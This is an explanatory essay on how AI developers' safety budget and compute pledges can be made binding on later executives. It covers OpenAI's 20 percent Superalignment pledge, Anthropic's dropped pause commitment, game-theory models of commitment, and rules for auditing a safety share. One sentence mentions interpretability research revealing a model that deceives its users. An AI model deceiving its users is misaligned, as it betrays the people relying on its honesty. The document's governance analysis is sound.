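# Making AI companies' safety spending and compute commitments bind future leadership

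## Why safety budgets are hard to commit in advance

Companies that develop advanced AI systems depend on compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Some of it goes to safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause serious harm, and much more goes to capability research, which aims to make models more capable. A developer can promise in advance to devote a fraction of its compute or spending, called the safety share, to safety. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI did this in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Such a promise is hard to keep in force after the people who made it leave.

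Suppose a chief executive promises a fifth of her company's compute to safety research, then leaves two years later. Her successor has a product launch in six weeks and too few chips for it. Ordinarily, nothing stops him from taking the safety team's share. He breaks no contract or law by doing so, and he may not even have to announce the change, since outsiders never saw the allocation.

A company's budget lasts only until the next one. Executives draft it, the board approves it, and managers shift resources within it during the year. Companies can reallocate compute faster than that. OpenAI reassesses its regular compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. OpenAI's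 president, Greg Brockman, told taekim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets compute.

These arguments are intense because the chips have other uses. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that compute used for safety research doesn't serve customers or improve the company's best model. By its own figures, Anthropic spent about $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Committing a fifth of the total to safety would have taken about $1.8 billion, three quarters of what it spent serving those customers. The company also says customer demand exceeds its available compute, so a successor who took chips back from safety could probably sell much of their output at once. At OpenAI, Brockman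 complained in a company video, described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to invest in research.

A company keeps the revenue from a product launch, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a market failure, because a private company has less reason to pay to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

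### Who can reverse the decision

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware corporate law applies to them. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) is a company's highest internal document, and the board cannot change it alone except in minor respects. The bylaws rank below the charter and cover matters such as meetings, elections and the powers of officers. Stockholders can amend them, and so can the board if the charter allows it. A board resolution is a recorded vote of the directors, and a later board can undo it with another vote. A chief executive's public promise ranks below all of these.

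In Delaware, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. But the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes a system of deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. A stockholder who sued because the board had moved chips from safety to a product would usually struggle to win. Both companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. That widens what directors may consider, but it does not require them to spend 20 percent, or any other figure, on safety.

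Stockholders have no right to run day-to-day operations, as Open Casebook explains, so they cannot vote to return the chips to the safety team. They can, however, elect new directors, who can appoint a new chief executive. A durable promise therefore has to bind future executives, directors and controlling owners. Founders can use section 141(a)'s exception for the charter to write in limits on the board that a resolution cannot impose.

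### A plan that stops being best when it falls due

Some successors will care less about safety, but the promise can fail even if the same well-meaning people stay in charge, because a plan that is best when they announce it may not be best for them when it falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency. The classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which is about governments.

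One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will build no levees. People build anyway because they foresee that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. The government then builds the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone copy it, but an inventor who expected that would have had little reason to invent. Governments avoid this problem by fixing the life of a patent in advance.

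Kydland and Prescott make the general point with a two-period model. People act in the first period based on what they expect policy to be in the second. A planner choosing at the start takes that influence into account. A policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period does not, because she cannot change what people have already done. The two choices coincide only if expectations about later policy don't affect earlier actions, or if changes in those actions don't affect the final result. Otherwise, they can differ even when the later policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) therefore describes present and future policymakers as distinct players in a game.

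The same applies to an AI company so far as other people act on its promise. A researcher may turn down another job to join the safety team, a legislator may decide that regulation can wait, and a rival may decide how fast to go. Suppose a lab promises to spend a share of next year's compute on safety. The rival chooses now whether to hold back and fund safety at the same level, or to race. A year later, the lab's leaders see what the rival did and choose whether to keep the promise or divert the chips to a launch.

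| | Lab keeps the share | Lab diverts the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | Lab 8, rival 8 | Lab 10, rival 2 |
| Rival races | Lab 2, rival 6 | Lab 5, rival 5 |

If the rival has held back, the lab gets 10 by diverting its safety budget and 8 by keeping its word. If the rival has raced, the lab gets 5 by diverting and 2 by keeping its word. So the lab diverts either way. The rival foresees this and races, because it gets 5 by racing and only 2 by holding back, and both end up with 5. If the lab had been unable to divert, the rival would have held back, because it would have gotten 8 by holding back and 6 by racing. Both would then have had 8, which is 3 more than they get when the lab is free to divert.

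This argument assumes the rival will respond to a credible promise. If the rival would race regardless, a lab that binds itself gets 2 instead of 5. For such cases, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends that a lab commit to act if it gets assurance that the other leading labs will too, and explain how they could give that assurance. In the table, if a lab is bound to keep its share only when the rival holds back, the rival gets 8 by holding back and 5 by racing, and the lab gets at least 5 either way.

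A conditional promise still has to be believable. The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar game in which both players prefer to cooperate, but whoever moves second gains by cheating. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the players can solve this if at least one makes an enforceable promise, because the other can then safely move first. According to the Nobel Prize (2005) account of his work, a commitment works if it is irreversible or if undoing it would bring a large loss, but fails if it can be reversed with little loss. In the table, the penalty for diverting has to exceed 2 to deter a lab whose rival has held back and 3 to deter one whose rival has raced, so a penalty of 4 is enough in both cases.

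Schelling also saw that whoever is owed such a penalty may agree to waive it for less. Suppose the lab must pay the 4 to an outside claimant if it breaks its promise. The claimant receives nothing if the lab keeps its promise, so a claimant who cares only about money gains by selling the lab a release for 1. The lab then diverts the chips and nets 9 instead of 8. Schelling suggested choosing a third party who is hard to reach or has little reason to give way, or spreading the claim over so many people that negotiating with all of them would cost too much. For a safety share, this suggests giving the right of enforcement to someone who wants the research done and would not sell a release.

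### Asking for an amount and making it stick

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known call for reserving a share of AI budgets for safety in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety. They called on major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least one-third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets to a list of technical problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". The list is broad enough to include reducing bias as well as honest behavior under oversight, ways to understand a model's inner workings and tests for dangerous capabilities.

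For comparison, Anthropic put 6 percent of its AI R&D compute into safety during a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since one is a share of money and the other a share of compute, and Bengio and colleagues' categories may well be wider than Anthropic's. But these differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than five to one.

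A company that agreed to the one-third tomorrow could still go back to 6 percent under its next chief executive. Bengio and colleagues proposed strong governance measures, including outside auditors with deep access to models, legal liability and government power to halt development, but they attached none of these to the budget figure. In one scenario of Gan's model, extra safety compute, most of it spent early and all of it taken from customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The starting risk is an assumption borrowed from another group's worked example. The model also assumes what a real commitment has to secure: that a regulator can observe how the lab uses its compute and enforce the allocation, and that the lab has no private objective of its own.

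*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. That is probably a little too strong, because a company can also hand over money or chips that it has no power to take back, and then nobody needs to force it to do anything more. But a public statement of intent that no outsider can enforce is close to the kind of easily reversed commitment that fails Schelling's test.

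### Five questions to ask of any mechanism

Charters, trusts, contracts and statutes can each include a safety commitment, and they fail at different points. The same five questions help identify where each one fails.

1. How much, and of what base? The base is the total of which the safety share is a fraction. A fifth of the chips a company holds on signing day is only a tenth of its supply once that supply has doubled, and in Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months. A fifth of all compute in use would grow along with the total. Schelling gives an older case of a missing base. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan declared that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. It had not fixed the starting figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not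 believable.

2. Who can change it, and by what vote? The amendment threshold is the set of votes needed to change or remove a rule. It may be the chief executive's word, a majority of the board, a vote of stockholders or the consent of an outsider. A high threshold protects little if one person controls all the votes.

3. Does it run without a new decision? A self-executing commitment takes effect by a formula or an event, with no fresh choice by management. Bengio and colleagues wanted government policies of this sort, which would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. Without such a feature, every quarterly review gives a successor another chance to say no, although a formula also removes the chance to correct a mistake.

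4. Who can see whether the company keeps it? Schelling noted that a pledge of reputation works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. AI companies have a mixed record on promises that outsiders can at least partly check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments drawn up in 2023 and found results from 83.3 percent down to 13.3 percent. Safety spending is harder to check than most of these: according to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus does not disclose how much the company has spent on safety research.

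5. Who can enforce it, and with what remedy? Schelling remarked that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise, because nobody will rely on a party they cannot hold to its word. The size of the remedy matters as well as its existence. If a court would only award damages, and the damages are smaller than the profit from the launch, the successor can pay them and take the chips. An order to hand the chips back would leave him without them for the launch.

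## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and other promises that were revised

OpenAI published its pledge on July 5, 2023, under the names of two researchers. Ilya Sutskever was a cofounder, the chief scientist and a board member. Jan Leike ran the company's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they announced that they would lead a new Superalignment team. It aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years.

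The compute pledge appears twice in the post, in slightly different words. In the opening summary, Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later they wrote that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. They called the new team their main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. They also wrote that the team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer.

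Some people repeated the pledge in a simpler and larger form. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips the company had not yet bought.

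### Refused requests and a dissolved team

Ten months later, the team had received far less than 20 percent in the regular quarterly budget, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The Fortune investigation drew on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but the sources said managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

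Leike supported part of this publicly, under his own name, when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". This is good evidence of a shortage, but he did not say how large it was.

It is less clear whether a change in leadership caused the shortage. In November 2023 the board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at OpenAI. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after this, and sources told him that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. Both accounts may be right. Altman was chief executive when OpenAI made the pledge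 and, apart from that brief interruption, when it refused the chips, so this was not a case of a new chief executive discarding a predecessor's promise.

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and setting out a different approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical methods for making future ones safe. Although a company can reasonably change its mind about which safety research is most useful, OpenAI had promised the compute for the kind of work it was now playing down.

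### The pledge restated

On July 22, 2024, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor the pledge, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They asked what steps the company was taking if it did, and what percentage of its compute was going to safety research if it did not. They too used the larger version of the pledge, describing it as 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" without mentioning July 2023.

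Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also maintained that the company had always meant the pledge to cover safety work in general, not one team. In an August 1 post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July.

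Altman's version changed the original promise. He added "at least" and left out "secured to date", so the pledge could mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, however much it grew. But he also widened the purpose from superintelligence alignment to all safety efforts, and he gave no end date. Leike and Sutskever had distinguished their team's work from OpenAI's existing work on current models. If that existing work now counts, OpenAI can meet part of the pledge by relabelling work it already does.

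OpenAI can argue that it has not broken the pledge. The longer version dedicated the compute to a problem rather than a team, and its authors said they expected many teams to work on it. A manager who refuses chips to one team may be giving them to another. The four years also run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that OpenAI has missed the total. Its case is weaker because neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute safety work had received so far, which would have been the simplest way to answer Kahn's sources.

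In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. In passages quoted in Zvi's commentary *OpenAI #16*, they valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told them that it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Researchers there believed that the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who by this account told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

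Leike also told the reporters that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A promise used to retain staff becomes time-inconsistent because researchers stay for the compute they expect, and once they have stayed, the company has less reason to provide it.

These accounts agree, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Kahn's half a dozen sources and The New Yorker's four may include some of the same people, and many were close to the team that lost out. On the other hand, Kahn's sources took a risk by talking, since they said they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. No one has published the allocation records. The team probably got a small fraction of what its members expected, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the company as a whole has spent on safety.

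The wider version of the pledge may also be getting harder to define. Tech Brew, summarizing the same investigation, reports that Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". What a promise to fund "safety efforts" requires depends heavily on whether safety-adjacent projects count.

### How much compute the pledge required

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

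The differences are large for a fast-growing company. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and that this tripled every year. The table gives the compute in use for safety each year under four readings, with its share of the total in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
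| A fifth of the whole fleet | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |
| Twenty units kept running | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| Five units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| One unit a year, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |

A fifth of the whole fleet provides 40 times as much compute over the four years as five units a year, yet people could describe either as OpenAI's 20 percent pledge. A fifth of the fleet exceeds twenty units kept running only because the fleet grows.

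The word "secured" is also ambiguous. It could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also chips under contract for later delivery. In the second case, the 100 units would represent more compute, including some chips that did not exist yet.

The New Yorker's sources put the team's share at one to two percent of the company's compute, but the pledge was 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. If the fleet grew smoothly and tripled in a year, it would have reached about 250 units when OpenAI disbanded the team. One to two percent of that is 2.5 to 5 units. The smallest total the pledge could mean, spread evenly, requires 5 units. So although the reported share seems to be a tenth or less of what OpenAI promised, its upper end might just meet the pledge on that reading. Both ends would fall far short if OpenAI had owed 20 units throughout. The complaint about old chips is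 also weaker evidence than it seems, because compute secured by July 2023 was bound to be among the company's older hardware a year later.

The least demanding reading of the pledge, which would let OpenAI hold back most of the compute until the last year, is still not a natural one. Leike and Sutskever were recruiting researchers to solve an urgent problem in four years, and such a delay would have made little sense. It would also give up much of the benefit in Gan's model, where most of the extra safety compute comes early. But the wording allows it, and OpenAI never published a schedule that would rule it out.

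### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's exit clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop work in certain circumstances, but it did not reserve a set share of resources for safety. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

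Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on all the leading developers together. If one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

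This is the position of the lab in the earlier two-company example, which does better by breaking its word when its rival races. In response, the new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds some commitments that apply only where Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, much as AI Lab Watch recommends. In principle that is an improvement, since a company is more likely to keep a promise if it can do so without falling behind its rivals.

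The unconditional part of the policy, however, is now softer. Anthropic will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grade itself on them in public, but it describes these as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it is failing to meet it. Anthropic says it is publishing the goals because some of this work is hard to prioritize and resource, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. But the plans do not include budgets. For example, Anthropic will "resource and complete" ambitious security projects once its models can greatly accelerate AI research, but it does not state an amount.

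People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now regard any safety commitment by an AI lab as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved in the policy, replies that Anthropic could always revise it and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author grants that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. If the post is right about the terms, Anthropic did not break them, but the pause was never a binding commitment. The policy is evidently easy to revise, since Anthropic lists three further versions between April 2 and May 26, 2026, though it publishes each with its changes marked.

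According to Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This resembles a conditional promise, and a lab has a reason to want one if it would otherwise be the only lab holding back. But OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met. The clause would be much harder to abuse if a third party had to certify that a rival had dropped its protections.

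An AI company may hold back even when no rule requires it to. Rodriguez notes that in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. She calls this an expensive and admirable decision. But it was made by the managers OpenAI had at the time, and different managers could have continued the run.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

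In the same month as OpenAI's pledge, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording for each, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 75.6 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

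The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first, just ahead of Anthropic at 80.0 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies did, came last. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

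OpenAI could get the highest score for a period in which it disbanded its Superalignment team because the study did not measure spending. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing AI safety research, and a company could earn it with a small program as easily as with a fifth of its compute. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other behavior conflicted with it. They also excluded leaks and press reports, so the Fortune investigation could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

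One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, comes a little closer to budgets. The researchers looked for documents showing that the company gave such a team adequate resources, real authority or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI scored zero, which means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. This does not show that OpenAI underfunded its teams, because a company might fund a team generously without publishing anything about it.

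The study is more useful as a guide to writing promises that outsiders can check. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state a specific goal, say what evidence would show they had met it, and report progress publicly, perhaps six months after making the promise. A six-month report on OpenAI's pledge would have been due in January 2024, four months before Leike's team was disbanded, and he could have cited it when the team asked for chips.

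### Wording, visibility and enforcement

The five questions show where each of these promises gave way.

| | OpenAI's 20 percent | Anthropic's pause | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much, and of what base? | A dated base with no yearly schedule | No amount, but a stated trigger | No amounts |
| Who can change it? | OpenAI | Anthropic | Each company, for its own conduct |
| Does it run without a new decision? | No, managers set compute budgets quarterly | Only in part, since Anthropic judged its own models | No |
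| Who can see whether the company keeps it? | Insiders | The public can see changes to the policy | The public sees what each company publishes |
| Who can enforce it? | No outsider | No outsider | No outsider |

OpenAI's pledge was vaguely worded, and outsiders could not see how much compute safety work was getting. Fixing one problem would not have fixed the other. If the senators had been able to inspect every allocation record in July 2024, they would have learned how many chips safety work was getting, but not whether that was too few, because OpenAI had never set an amount for the first year. If OpenAI had set a clear schedule but kept the records private, the senators could not have checked whether it was meeting that schedule.

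The senators could ask for a justification, but they could not check the answer or punish a bad one. This falls short of accountability under the definition used in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which requires that outsiders be able to observe what an organization does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by AI labs the weakest in design, though this is his judgment alone.

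Anthropic's commitment to pause was worded more clearly, and the company announced that it was dropping it. Observers knew at once what had changed, and many complained. Anthropic had evidently decided that the criticism would hurt it less than being bound while its rivals were not. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on company frameworks of this kind in writing their laws, but in February 2026 Anthropic could still remove the pause from its policy.

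Enforcement depends on the wording. If Leike's team had held a contract in May 2024 entitling it to sue for the compute exactly as the July 2023 post described it, OpenAI could have replied that nothing was due until July 2027. A judge who rejected that argument would still have had to choose between awarding 5 percent and 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 each year, and the text gave no basis for choosing.

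## Defining and auditing a safety share

With a clear schedule, a judge could have determined how much compute OpenAI owed each year, but a company can meet a clear schedule with its worst chips or with work it already planned to do. Anyone drafting a safety share also has to decide what to measure, what total to measure it against and what counts as safety. If the drafter leaves any of these open, future leaders can settle it in whatever way requires the least from the company.

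### Units, base and period

A dollar commitment can cover salaries as well as chips, and accountants already record spending. But the company decides how to value its own chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, according to the prospectus figures in Tom's Hardware, or about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. A company with those margins could value the safety team's chips at what customers would have paid for them, instead of at cost, and report almost seven times as much safety spending without giving the team any more chips. A dollar commitment should therefore value compute at cost. A compute commitment avoids this problem, although a company could still give plenty of chips to a team with too few researchers to use them.

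A share keeps pace with growth, unlike a fixed amount, but it gives the company a reason to understate the base from which the share is calculated. If the base covers only chips the company owns, a company that rents nearly all its chips has to commit almost nothing to safety. If it covers only jobs the company runs itself, the company can avoid the commitment by having a contractor do the training. If it includes capacity on order, the company and its critics will argue over chips that haven't been built yet. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has signed up for roughly $800 billion of further capacity. The safest base is probably all the compute available to the company or anyone working for it during the period, whoever owns the chips.

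That base should include inference (running a trained model), whether for customers or for the company's own staff. If the base excludes customer use, the company can reduce its obligation by recording some internal use as customer use. The base should also include idle chips, because a company could otherwise use them to hide spare capacity for capabilities work. But idle chips should never count towards the safety share, or the company could claim credit for reserving broken or unfinished machines for the safety team.

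A long averaging period lets a lab put off its safety obligation. Suppose a lab must give safety 20 percent of its compute over a calendar year, and its compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario. If it has 100 units in the first quarter, it will have about 141, 200 and 283 in the next three. The total is 724, so it owes safety about 145. It could give safety nothing for nine months and still comply by giving it 51 percent of the last quarter's compute. A chief executive who arrived in October would inherit the whole obligation and have a strong reason to repudiate it. A very short period is also awkward, because a large training run can take up much of a cluster for weeks. Requiring the full share every quarter would be a reasonable compromise.

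Chips also differ in quality. Suppose a lab has 100 old chips and 100 new ones, and each new chip does four times the work of an old one. If the lab gives its safety team 40 old chips, the team has 20 percent of the chips but only 8 percent of the computing power. A drafter can prevent this by converting every chip into a common unit, such as the output of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. But the company could game the conversion rate. A chip that is adequate for small experiments may be poor for large training runs, so the rate depends on the task, and the company would prefer the rate that gives its old chips the most credit. The auditor should therefore approve the rate. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not publish the proportions, so outsiders could not do the conversion.

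Even good chips are of limited use to a team whose jobs have low priority. Managers can give safety jobs the lowest priority, so that they run only when chips are idle and stop when another team needs them. If a ten-hour experiment is stopped after nine hours, the team may get no usable results, but the company will still record nine hours of safety compute. A commitment could count only jobs that have the same priority as the company's main training runs. At a minimum, the company should report how long safety jobs wait and how often it interrupts them.

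### Work that is both safety and capability research

Defining the base carefully is not much use if the company can decide for itself what counts as safety. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, argues that regulators will find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research. The company knows far more than the regulator about what a project is for, and most research will probably be a mixture of the two anyway.

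Training on human feedback, for example, can make a model both safer and more capable. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that rate higher. This can teach it to refuse to help build a weapon, and also to follow instructions and write better code. A single training run often does both. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, can also serve both purposes. It might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, or show engineers why their training method wastes compute.

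Other work is clearly protective but isn't research. Safeguard classifiers are models that check for misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Running them takes more compute as a company gains customers, so counting them would make its "safety" compute rise with its sales. Security keeps thieves from taking a model that could do great harm, but the model is also among the company's most valuable assets, so the company would pay to protect it even without a safety commitment.

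All this gives a company a lot of room to relabel other work as safety. Suppose a lab has promised 20 percent of its compute to safety and divides 100 units as in the table. Post-training is the stage after a model's main training, when developers shape how it behaves, often with human feedback.

| Use | Units | Counted in a strict report | Counted with classifiers | Counted with post-training too |
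|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Post-training | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Other capability research | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving customers | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reported safety share** | | **4%** | **8%** | **20%** |

The lab's reported safety share rises from 4 percent to 20 percent without any change in how it uses its chips. Each reclassification has some basis, since classifiers do prevent misuse and post-training does make models refuse dangerous requests. If the lab also excludes idle chips and compute used to serve customers from the total, it can report 20 units out of 72, or 28 percent. OpenAI's restated pledge would allow this accounting, although nobody has shown that the company used it.

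### A definition that resists relabelling

AI Futures Project suggests that companies publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

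Another approach is to define capability research broadly and let the company keep whatever falls outside the definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026) do this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply consistently. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet both requirements, but they reject this partly because it would leave no compute for safety. They would still rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI progress.

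A drafter could combine the two ideas in a definition like this:

> Safety compute is compute used for research intended to measure or reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. The developer must record this purpose before the work starts, and must publish the code and results within six months, or before using them in its own models if that is sooner. Training a model for release or general internal use does not count, nor does running safeguards or security systems. If a project is also intended to improve a model's performance, none of its compute counts. The safety share is safety compute divided by all compute available to the developer, or to anyone working for it, during the quarter.

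Under this definition, the lab in the table has a safety share of 4 percent. Its classifiers don't count because they are safeguards in use, and its post-training doesn't count because it produces a model for release. To reach 20 percent, the lab would have to move 16 units from something else. It could still lie about its intentions, but it would have to give the results to its rivals.

This strict definition excludes some valuable work. A lab gets no credit for post-training, which may do the most to make its current models safe. It could even raise its reported share from 4 to 8 percent by switching off its classifiers and giving the chips to safety researchers, while its products became more dangerous. To discourage this, the company should separately report the resources it puts into classifiers, safety post-training and security, so that outsiders can see cuts to work that doesn't count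 towards the share.

The publication rule also excludes work that is dangerous to publish. If a lab tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the detailed results could themselves help someone make one. Much security research has the same problem. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions in advance and let researchers ask auditors for others case by case, but a company would have an incentive to stretch them. The group also warns that too much openness could make safety work less relevant, because a company might keep its newest code out of experiments that it has to publish. Under a rival proposal, which the group considers competitive, auditors would confirm that a project is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. This would exclude fewer good projects, but it relies on the auditors'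 judgment in cases where the company knows more than they do.

A compute share also leaves out research that needs few chips. Westover and Sheffield can ignore such work because they want to limit the compute that goes into capability research. But a commitment meant to increase safety research has to account for it, because a theorist who uses almost no compute might do more good than an experiment that uses a thousand chips. A company might therefore need to commit money for safety researchers' salaries as well as compute.

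### Verified compute allocation disclosures

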